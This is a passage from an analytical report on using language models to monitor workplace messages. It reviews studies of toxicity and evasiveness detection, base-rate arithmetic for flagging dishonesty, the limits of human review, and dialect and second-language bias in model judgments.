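*When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by about ten people. The average agreement score for personal attacks was 0.90 out of 1. That score is less impressive than it looks, because only 13.5% of the comments were attacks and a rater who always answered "no attack" would have matched the majority 86.5% of the time. Still, the raters were unanimous on roughly half of the comments.

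Chen and Yu then gave twelve language models a sample in which about half the comments were uncivil. The models were 81% to 90% accurate on personal attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 84% of the attacks, and 89% of its flags were correct. Amazon's Nova Lite caught only 61%. A small Llama model caught 97%, but 22% of its flags were wrong. That share would be higher in an ordinary inbox, where attacks are much rarer.

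Newer models can still make crude mistakes. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a smaller sample toxic. The word "you" drove many of the false flags. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

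Work email often uses the word "you", so this bias could be a serious problem for employers. Yue found the same bias on Reddit, Wikipedia and the social network Gab, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, so work email would need separate testing.

### Harassment over many messages

Whether a message is harassment can depend on the whole series it belongs to, including the replies. A manager who once writes "Still at your desk?" to a junior colleague is making conversation, but sending it at eleven every night for two months, after she has asked him to stop, may be harassment. Published tests mostly score single comments or single threads, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would detect such a pattern.

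The closest evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers discuss bugs and proposed changes to software. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, judged whole conversations. They counted language as toxic if it could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, but exempted harsh but professional criticism of code. Two researchers using this definition reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.78 on 200 conversations that software had picked out as difficult, and 0.978 on 500 of the others. This suggests that people can agree about conduct in a work discussion if they have a precise definition of what to look for.

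Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, judged 898 conversations that people had already labelled. It correctly passed all 696 harmless ones but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Claude Haiku made the opposite error with news comments, flagging harmless ones as toxic, so an employer can't assume that a model will make the same kind of error on workplace messages.

The choice of model matters at least as much. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave several models the same items, half of them harmful, from seven public safety tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, another small open model, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did better than either, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones. The items included requests to chatbots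 and statements about ethnic groups, so the exact rates won't carry over to office chat.

### Rudeness and passive aggression

Whether a message is rude depends on the workplace. "This is wrong, redo it" may be normal in a restaurant kitchen and shocking in a university office. To judge this correctly, a model needs the workplace's own standard, which the employer has to supply.

*Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (Akben and Satko, 2025) reports one of the few tests on workplace email. The researchers inserted microaggressions, which are small slights against someone's race, sex or other group, into 500 of 1,000 emails. Two raters who didn't know how the emails had been made judged them with a kappa above 0.75. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o mini to find the microaggressions, 98% of its flags were correct, but it missed half of the altered emails.

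GPT-4o mini then compared the emails in pairs and chose the more offensive one in each, and the Elo system used to rate chess players turned these choices into a ranking. This method caught 82% of the altered emails, but the share of flagged emails that had been altered fell to 82%. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and a newer one may do better. However, a slight that arises in a real conversation may be harder to spot than a sentence inserted into an unrelated email.

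Passive aggression is harder to recognise because the hostility is meant to be deniable. "As per my last email" can be a rebuke or just a pointer to an attachment. In the GitHub study, subtle criticism and rising tension were among the best predictors that a model had misjudged a conversation. Conversations with open hostility towards a person were comparatively easy to judge.

Sarcasm also often contains a legitimate complaint. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that spots toxic workplace messages and rewrites them politely. One of its examples is "Sure, let's ignore the data again like we did last quarter." If the team did ignore the data, a manager should hear that complaint despite its sour tone. The tool's classifiers were trained on tweets that other researchers had collected using a list of hate-speech terms, and a trial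 in a real organisation was planned but had not yet been run. High accuracy on those tweets is weak evidence that the tool can handle office sarcasm.

Models also differ over what counts as tactful. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models wrote emails as an HR officer dealing with difficult situations. Weaker judge models preferred blunt emails, while stronger judges preferred subtle ones. GPT-4o, the main judge, passed 23.5% of the human attempts and 48% to 54% of the attempts by language models, whose emails were more formal and empathetic. The models may have been more tactful, or GPT-4o may just favour that style. If it just favours the style, it could judge an employee who writes their own emails to be ruder than a colleague who has a chatbot write them.

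### Evasive answers

A reply is evasive if it doesn't answer the question. Judging this is a narrower task than judging whether the writer is lying, and a reader can often do it from the question and the reply.

People agree fairly well on how evasive an answer is as long as the categories are broad. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied company executives' answers to financial analysts. When raters sorted the answers into five levels of evasiveness, their agreement (kappa) was below 0.5. With three levels (direct, intermediate and fully evasive), it was 0.835. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 for raters sorting answers from White House interviews into three categories, and 0.48 for nine types of evasion. In a Romanian version of the task, *PolERo* (2026), agreement was weakest on "deflection", a word managers might well put in a prompt.

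On the three-level task, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 scored between 81% and 85% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false flags and gives each category equal weight. Two human raters scored 89% when compared with each other. The models are nearly as good as people at this task, at least for executives speaking to analysts.

The errors are less reassuring for employees. Ma and colleagues also trained a small model of their own, which matched the larger ones. About half of its mistakes were direct answers that it rated as partly evasive, typically because the speaker had hedged. One executive, asked whether something was still expected to happen, said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct", but the model treated the vague timing as evasion. A careful employee who writes "should be done by Thursday, I think" could be misjudged in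 the same way.

*EvasionBench* defines an open refusal to answer as fully evasive. Under that definition, an HR officer who writes "I can't discuss another employee's medical leave" is being evasive, even though she is doing her job properly. A correct flag for evasiveness therefore shows that a question went unanswered, but not necessarily that anyone did anything wrong.

### "Uncooperative", "disingenuous" and the missing thread

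No published test seems to measure how well models, or people, can pick out an "uncooperative" or "disingenuous" colleague from messages. Such a test would be hard to design, because calling someone disingenuous is a claim about what they privately believed, which brings in all the problems of detecting lies, and calling someone uncooperative presumes that they should have cooperated.

Suppose a site manager asks a technician to sign the inspection certificate for a crane, and the technician replies:

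> No. I'm not signing it. Please stop asking me.

The reply looks like obstruction when read without the earlier messages in the thread. In those messages, the technician reported that the device that stops the crane from lifting too much had failed its test, and the manager answered that the client was arriving at noon and the repair could wait. With that context, the refusal looks like a justified safety objection, and disciplining the technician for it would be a dangerous mistake.

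Even the full thread may not be enough to judge the technician's refusal. The refusal is harder to defend if the maintenance log shows that someone replaced the device that morning and told the technician. A model could usefully report that the technician refused a request, any reason given in the thread, and what the log shows. A reviewer can check each of these. Calling the technician "uncooperative" would add only an opinion about who was right.

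Giving a model the thread doesn't guarantee a better verdict, either. In Yue's news comments, Haiku judged replies to be more toxic the deeper they were in a thread, while the crowd's labels showed toxicity declining slightly. When Haiku also had the comment that each reply was answering, the gap between its trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply. Most of the human raters had seen each comment alone, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the model. The result is still a reason to test a system on real threads before relying on it to interpret them.

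### Does the same message get the same verdict?

Haiku usually gives the same verdict when it judges the same comment twice. When Yue resubmitted about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of the verdicts changed. At that rate, a company that screens 100,000 messages a week would get a different verdict on about 2,400 of them if it ran them again.

A model's verdict probably changes mainly on borderline messages. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero, and gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar split for GPT-4.1 mini with randomness switched on. The model never changed its verdict on 10 of 29 tasks, but changed it more than 20% of the time on 8 others. Both experiments concerned the quality of chatbot answers rather than employees' conduct, but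 a model's verdict might also change on a terse email that could be rude or merely hurried.

A model can also be very consistent and still be swayed by the order in which it sees the answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pair of answers again. When the two answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs in one test and 37% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on only 2% to 4%.

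Changing the prompt can affect verdicts much more than running the same prompt again, for abuse as well as honesty. GPT-4o mini missed half of the planted microaggressions when asked a direct question, but 18% when asked to make a comparison. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four models judged hate speech while playing each of 16 personality types, and their labels changed with the personality.

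Rahman and colleagues tested ways to catch the model's errors on the labelled GitHub conversations. Flagging answers in which the model gave low confidence caught 14% of its errors, and flagging those where a second model disagreed caught 5%. A small program trained on earlier errors caught 69%, but an employer would need messages that people had already labelled to build one.

### What a falling mood score can show

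An employer that runs sentiment analysis on a team's messages can track the average score each week. A sharp drop after months of steady scores is worth knowing about, particularly if nobody has said anything to the manager.

The mood score doesn't show what caused a drop. Too much work, a bad manager and a reorganisation can all cause the same drop. So can a cheerful colleague going on leave, or a week of server failures in which engineers keep writing "error" and "critical". An employer can narrow the possibilities by checking whether other reorganised teams show the same drop, but it will usually have to ask people. In *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says employers should combine this kind of monitoring with direct questions.

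Anna Tavis of New York University is more optimistic. She told Green that surveys are noisy, one-time snapshots, and she expects data from workplace communication systems to replace much of what they do. She may be right about measuring mood, but measuring a team's unhappiness more precisely wouldn't show whether the manager caused it, and it would be unfair to treat the score as evidence against the manager.

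### Finding abuse that nobody reports

The GitHub study supports the main argument for these tools, which is that they can find abuse without a complaint from the victim. Rahman and colleagues ran a model small enough for their own hardware on 124,757 conversations. Their error-finding program picked out 1,874 for people to check, which took about 16 hours. The final count was 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76% of the total.

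The researchers also checked 5,000 of the conversations that the program had not picked out. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled harmless, 4 were toxic, which suggests that the process missed roughly 100 toxic conversations in the whole collection. Of the 200 that it had labelled toxic, 7 were harmless. These are very good results, though the estimate of missed abuse rests on only four cases. The reviewers could see the model's label and explanation for the conversations the program had picked out, which may have swayed them.

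Of the 169 labels that the reviewers corrected, 155 were for toxic conversations that the model had marked as harmless. A similar system has a good chance of missing a workplace bully who avoids open insults. An employer can reasonably use a model to find slurs and threats that nobody has reported, but it would be a mistake to dismiss an employee's complaint because the model found nothing.

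## How many employees would be wrongly flagged, and does human review help?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 messages, 200 of them dishonest, through a model built to detect dishonesty. The model correctly classifies 75% of the dishonest messages and 75% of the honest ones, about the average for trained classifiers in published tests. It flags 150 of the 200 dishonest messages and 2,450 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only 5.8% of its 2,600 flags are correct.

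Even a far better model would be wrong about most of the messages it flags. At 95% accuracy on both kinds of message, it would flag 190 dishonest messages and 490 honest ones, so 28% of the flags would be right. These inputs are illustrative, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Honest messages outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1 here, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than there are dishonest messages.

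### The arithmetic behind a flag

The share of flags that are right, or positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*:

PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The share of flagged messages that are dishonest is the proportion of all messages that are both dishonest and flagged, divided by the proportion of all messages that are flagged. With a base rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, that share is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.245), or 5.8%.

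The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. This model flags 75% of dishonest messages and 25% of honest ones, so it is three times as likely to flag a dishonest message as an honest one. This multiple is called the likelihood ratio. There are 49 honest messages for each dishonest one overall, and about 16 for each dishonest one among those flagged. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 49. A model that caught 75% of dishonest messages would then have to flag no more than about 1.5% of honest ones.

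Buyers seldom get the figure they need to work out how many employees would be wrongly flagged. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that predict which defendants will turn violent. It notes that the main studies validating such tools for pretrial use typically report the AUC (area under the curve) but rarely the PPV (the share of flags that are correct) at the threshold in use. The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen guilty case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. It doesn't depend on how rare guilty cases are, so a tool can have an excellent AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

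### How often do people lie at work?

The 2% base rate is a guess, and there seems to be no good measurement to replace it. Most research on how often people lie relies on their own reports, and little of it concerns work. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* recommends that researchers and practitioners establish a base rate for each setting, which few employers are likely to have done.

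The highest figure for email comes from a small 2004 study by Jeff Hancock of Cornell University. About 30 students kept a diary for a week and reported lying in 14% of their emails and 21% of their instant messages, according to Live Science's *Office Emails Loaded with Lies*. David Markowitz, who also ran the experiments on theories of lying, later repeated the exercise with 250 people. He reports in The Conversation's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?* that they too told the fewest lies per interaction by email, possibly because email leaves a record and gives people time to think. He also found that how much people lied depended more on the person than on the medium.

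Other estimates depend heavily on what counts as a lie. The National Communication Association estimates that one in every five interactions involves "some form of deception". In a diary study of 632 people over 91 days, lies made up 7% of communication, and almost 90% of those were little white lies. Few employers would want to investigate white lies such as "Great presentation!", and excluding them reduces the 7% to roughly 0.7%.

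The table shows how much this matters. The last row is the even split that researchers often use in tests.

| Share of messages that are dishonest | Flags that are right at 75% accuracy | Flags that are right at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 2% | 12% |
| 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 7% | 18% | 59% |
| 14% | 33% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

An employer who counts white lies gets a more flattering PPV, but many of the "correct" flags will then be for politeness.

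A few people also tell a disproportionate share of lies. In a survey of 1,000 Americans reported in Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day*, 59.9% said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours, while 5.3% told half of all the lies. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (Verigin, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among 194 people, six of whom told 38.5% of the lies. People who rated themselves as good liars were more likely to report lying to colleagues. So an employer may have a few people who lie a lot, and may want to add up each person's flags to find them.

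### Worse than always guessing "honest"

Tests on unbalanced sets of statements suggest that classifiers perform poorly when one kind of statement is rare. A meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues estimated average accuracy at 74.4% when the statements were evenly split, 77% when 60% of them fell in one class, and 83.6% when 90% did. In the last case, always guessing the more common class would have been more accurate, at 90%.

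In a batch of 1,000 messages with 100 lies, the average classifier would make about 164 mistakes. A program that labeled every message "honest" would make only 100, even though it would catch none of the lies. An employer therefore shouldn't accept a claim of "84% accurate" without asking what share of the test messages were honest.

### The polygraph calculation

The same problem arose with the polygraph, which the US government was using to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the expected results of testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, which the Council's committee thought was better than the polygraph could achieve in practice.

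If the examiners set the threshold to catch 80% of the spies, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, along with 1,598 loyal employees. If they raise the threshold so that fewer loyal employees fail, only 39 do, and the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

The committee also calculated how many innocent people a test implicates for each guilty one, and found that the base rate affected this number far more than the test's accuracy or threshold. Suppose investigators use a polygraph with an AUC of 0.80 on suspects who have a 50% chance of being guilty based on other evidence. If the threshold is set to catch half of the guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If the same test is used to screen a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, only 0.4% of those who fail are guilty. The National Research Council therefore warned that a test that works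 adequately in a criminal investigation may still be a poor screening tool.

The same applies to an employer. If one of six people with access to a file must have leaked it, and each denies it, a model with 75% accuracy would be right in about 38% of its accusations. That is much better than 5.8%, but most of its accusations would still be wrong. The 38% figure also holds only if the model stays as accurate when people are defending themselves. One model in the earlier experiments called most interviewees liars in that situation.

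Doctors use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but the committee noted that they generally have a more accurate second test for anyone who tests positive. The polygraph had no such second test, so the committee advised agencies that kept on screening to use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Employers are somewhat better placed when a message makes a claim that they can compare with records, but they also lack a second test when a model has only judged someone's tone to be evasive.

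### From messages to people

The calculations so far are per message, but employers discipline people, and each person sends thousands of messages. Suppose an honest employee sends 5,000 messages a year and the model has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, far lower than any figure in the tests of honesty. The employee would get an average of five false flags a year. If the errors are independent, so that one error doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%.

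An employer could ignore single flags and act only when someone collects several. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this approach for systems that monitor many attributes of each person. If a system makes *k* checks and an innocent person has probability *p* of matching on each, the expected number of false matches is λ = kp. The system raises an alert when a person's matches reach a threshold *m*. Here λ is 5. With a threshold of 10 flags, about 3% of honest employees would still trigger an alert each year, or 32 people in a workforce of 1,000. With a threshold of 15, hardly any would.

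That works only if the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A model tends to misread the same thing in the same way each time. If it shared the bias against the word "you" that Yue found, an employee who writes "Could you send me your figures?" all day would be wrongly flagged repeatedly, while a colleague who writes reports might never be.

If 1,000 honest employees each send 5,000 messages, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 5,000 false flags, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, nearly everyone gets a few flags. If they all fall on 50 people whose writing style the model misjudges, each of those 50 gets 100 flags and the other 950 get none. An honest employee's chance of getting any flag is then 5% rather than 99%, but no sensible threshold for the number of flags would protect those 50, because 100 flags look like overwhelming evidence.

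The best argument for scoring people is that totals average out random errors in individual verdicts. If a model is 75% accurate, an employee who lies in 10% of 5,000 messages can expect 1,500 flags, and one who lies in 1% can expect 1,275. If the errors are independent, that gap is about seven times the typical random variation in either total, so the employer could tell the two apart with near certainty even though most of the flags were wrong.

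However, this works only if the model is equally likely to misread both people. If it wrongly flags the second employee's honest messages just under 30% of the time instead of 25%, the totals are the same. A slightly blunt or hesitant style could easily cause that difference. Collecting more messages wouldn't help, because one model's flags are not independent evidence and the same error would affect the new ones too.

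### What it would take to validate a model

To support a claim that a model's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a vendor needs a large test. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false flags in *n* innocent messages would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 messages. A test of 3,000 innocent messages with no false flags therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a test of 100 messages with no false flags shows only that the rate is below about 3%.

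A single false flag raises the required test size to about 4,700 messages. Even a model with half the permitted error rate would probably produce at least one false flag in 3,000 messages, so a vendor should plan for a larger test.

A system that passes could still falsely flag an honest employee up to five times a year. To show that an honest employee's chance of even one false flag in a year is no more than 5%, a vendor would need to test the system on roughly 300,000 messages without a false flag.

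Someone also has to check that all these messages are innocent, which is much harder for honesty than for slurs. The messages should come from many people. If the model misreads one writer in 20, a test on 30 people's messages has a 21% chance of including none of those writers, however many messages each person contributes.

Measuring a model's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, requires known lies, which are scarce. If 2% of messages are lies, an employer would have to determine whether each of about 5,000 messages was true to find 100 lies. If the model then caught 75 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 82%.

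### Can a reviewer keep up?

Vendors such as Global Relay send each alert to an analyst. A false flag does little damage if the analyst recognises it as false, but reviewing every flag takes time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for analysts investigating possible computer network intrusions. At that pace, reviewing the 2,600 flags from the opening example would take about 217 hours. A firm whose 1,000 employees each sent 5,000 messages a year would need about 60 full-time reviewers, or about 16 with the 95% model.

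In five minutes, a reviewer could read a message and most of its thread but couldn't find the relevant records and speak to the writer, so they would mostly be rereading what the model had already judged. If reviewers recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, like the volunteers in Bond and DePaulo's pooled experiments, they would uphold about 70 of the 150 correct flags and 955 of the 2,450 false ones. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 5.8% to about 7%, but reviewers would dismiss more than half of the correct flags.

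### Do people reject a machine's accusations or follow them?

That estimate assumes that reviewers ignore the model's verdict. Experiments show that they don't, but the effect goes in different directions.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge ten statements each about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work. Half of the statements were lies. With each statement, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector and a slider showing its confidence. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts matched the stated accuracy.

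On a 100-point scale, participants moved the detector's "deceptive" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "truthful", but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 5 points towards "deceptive". The more confident the detector was in a "deceptive" verdict, the further they moved it. People's tendency to avoid the ends of a slider could explain some of this, but their corrections to "truthful" verdicts did not grow with the detector's confidence.

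This caution made the good detector worse. The 89% version's AUC fell from 0.90 on its own to 0.76 when people added their judgment. People didn't clearly improve the poor detector either. Its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, people who could adjust or overrule a classifier with 69% accuracy made the results no better than guessing.

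These results don't show that employers should drop human review. The participants' doubts about the accusations were mistaken because half of the statements were lies. If only 2% had been lies, as in the opening example, only about 14% of the 89% detector's accusations would have been correct, and participants would have been right to reject most of them. Participants also weren't rewarded for correct answers and knew of no consequences for the accused.

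von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, did attach money to the outcome. Each of 2,040 participants judged one statement about someone's weekend plans and earned a bonus for a correct answer, while an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers' classifier was 67% accurate. It caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies.

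Without the classifier, participants accused the writer 19% of the time, although they knew that half of the statements were lies, and 41% of their accusations were correct. When everyone saw the classifier's verdict, the accusation rate rose to 30%, and 61% of accusations were correct. In another group, participants could buy the verdict for five pence, and just under a third did. That group's accusation rate was 32%, but only 51% of its accusations were correct, no better than chance.

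When the classifier's verdict was "lie", 85% of the people who had bought it made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who were shown it automatically. When the researchers withheld the verdict from people who had asked to buy it, those people made accusations at a rate statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's, so the buyers weren't simply more suspicious to begin with.

The two experiments are fairly consistent, since people in both often rejected accusations they hadn't asked for. An analyst reviewing a queue of alerts is in a similar position. A manager who already doubts someone and pastes their emails into a chatbot is more like the buyers, and is probably the greater danger to an innocent employee.

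Research on other tasks gives more reason to worry that reviewers will defer to the model, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An alert system would encourage the same error if reviewers could confirm a flag with one click but had to justify dismissing it in writing.

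Experience may make reviewers less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% among members of the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the answer. A professional investigator may therefore be less deferential than a volunteer, but that doesn't make the investigator better at recognising a lie from its wording.

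### When investigators checked a computer's accusations

Michigan is a large real-world example, although it involved an older kind of software and benefit claimants instead of employees. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and impose penalties. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

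The program alone decided 40,195 of the cases, and the state later reversed 85% of those findings. The other 22,589 cases went to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those, so thousands of wrong accusations got past human review. The investigators probably helped, though the cases they received may have been different to begin with.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier progress report from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains why. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter, which could make them seem to have earned money in weeks when they had not. An investigator who relied on the same averages would reach the same wrong answer as the computer. In another 15%, the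 agency got new information by contacting the claimant. In 5%, there had been no overpayment and therefore no fraud.

Most of the people whose findings the state eventually reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. The records could show the overpayment but not the person's intent.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a model's errors only with information that the model lacked or misread. Checking a factual claim requires the original records, including any that arrived after the flag, while judging an alleged threat or insult requires the whole thread and some knowledge of the people involved. The reviewer should also hear from the employee before deciding, as the Michigan agency found when it belatedly contacted claimants.

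People defer less to an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models rely on software tools. The paper also reports that explanations can increase deference, but reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy to check. A reviewer can check "The test log lists nine units, and the email says twelve" against both documents, but can check "The tone suggests evasiveness" only by rereading the same email.

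Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers achieves little if their queue contains only messages it flagged. An employer can fix that by mixing in a random sample of unflagged messages, which also exposes what the model misses. Reviewers should know what share of past flags were correct, and dismissing a flag should take no more effort than upholding it.

Better evidence can make human review much more accurate. Suppose a reviewer with access to records upholds 90% of the correct flags in the opening example and dismisses 98% of the false ones. They would uphold 135 correct accusations and 49 wrong ones, so 73% would be right. But if each check took half an hour, reviewing the 2,600 flags from 10,000 messages would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. Most employers would find it cheaper to start with a specific complaint or a discrepancy in the accounts and check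 only the few relevant messages.

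## Are some groups wrongly flagged more often?

Even if an employer hides employees' names, race, nationality and medical history from a model, their messages will still reveal some of this information. Someone who grew up speaking African American English might write "they be late every Monday", meaning that it happens regularly. Someone who learned English as an adult might leave out "the", and an autistic colleague might answer only the literal question. A model that associates these habits with rudeness, carelessness or dishonesty will wrongly flag some groups more often than others, even without data on who belongs to them.

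Researchers have studied this bias most thoroughly for dialect. They have barely tested whether models call honest people liars more often in some groups than in others.

### Dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing people recordings in different dialects and asking what they think of the speaker. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models tweets in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writer. The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "rude" and "aggressive". But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's associations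 were all positive.

They also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. This shows that dialect alone can affect a verdict, though a sensible employer wouldn't decide a case this way. Larger models were more prejudiced than smaller ones. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive, made the models' open stereotypes more favorable but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

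Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including rudeness, aggression and politeness. All three models rated the African American English versions less favourably. The differences were often small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, but DeepSeek V3's grew by an average of 52% when it rated both versions side by side. An employer might have a model compare emails in pairs because this helped GPT-4o mini find more microaggressions in Akben and Satko's test, but it could also increase the model's bias against dialect.

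The most direct evidence on flags for abuse, as opposed to ratings of tone, comes from older classifiers. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the writers identified themselves as African American. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

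Most of these tests used tweets with strong dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of these features produced stronger stereotypes, so an email with one dialect phrase should produce weaker ones. Office chat is probably riskier because people write more like they talk there.

Some newer tests include words about honesty. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, African American English made "shady" 23% more likely as a description of a tenant and 74% more likely for a neighbour, and made "trustworthy" less likely for a tenant. Nigerian Pidgin made "corrupt" 68% more likely for a tenant.

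Those percentages are for the words with the largest differences. The average effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person liked red or blue. The models also linked formal Nigerian English to fewer negative words than standard American English, so they weren't simply penalising Nigerians. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, but two native speakers checked them.

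The bias also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on pairs of Wikipedia passages, one in a regional dialect and the other in standard German. The models had to choose which writer each adjective described. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (every choice fits the stereotype), GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.99 for "careless". The forced choice probably exaggerates how harshly a model would judge one message on its own. But in 18 of the 20 comparisons where model size made a significant difference, the larger model in a family was more biased, so an employer can't count on a more capable model to fix this.

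One possible cause is that models have seen too little dialect to interpret it well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters disproportionately remove it. But unfamiliarity can't explain all of the bias. When Bui and colleagues added random errors to standard German, the models were less biased against it than against real dialect on every trait except friendliness.

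### Second-language writers

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) reports the test closest to workplace email. The researchers collected emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request, along with versions that native speakers had rewritten with the same content. They then had 1,536 Japanese people and six language models rate the writers on a five-point scale, without telling them anything about the writers.

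People rated the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency and 0.57 points lower on a scale of intelligence, competence and education. On a scale that combined "trustworthy", "approachable" and "considerate", the gap was 0.49 points. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gap on the competence scale was 0.62 points, slightly larger than the human one. No model's gap on the scale that included trustworthiness was larger than 0.38 points.

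The models' explanations for their ratings were mostly about the learners' language and rarely mentioned competence, even though the models had rated the learners lower on it. An analyst reading those explanations could easily miss the bias.

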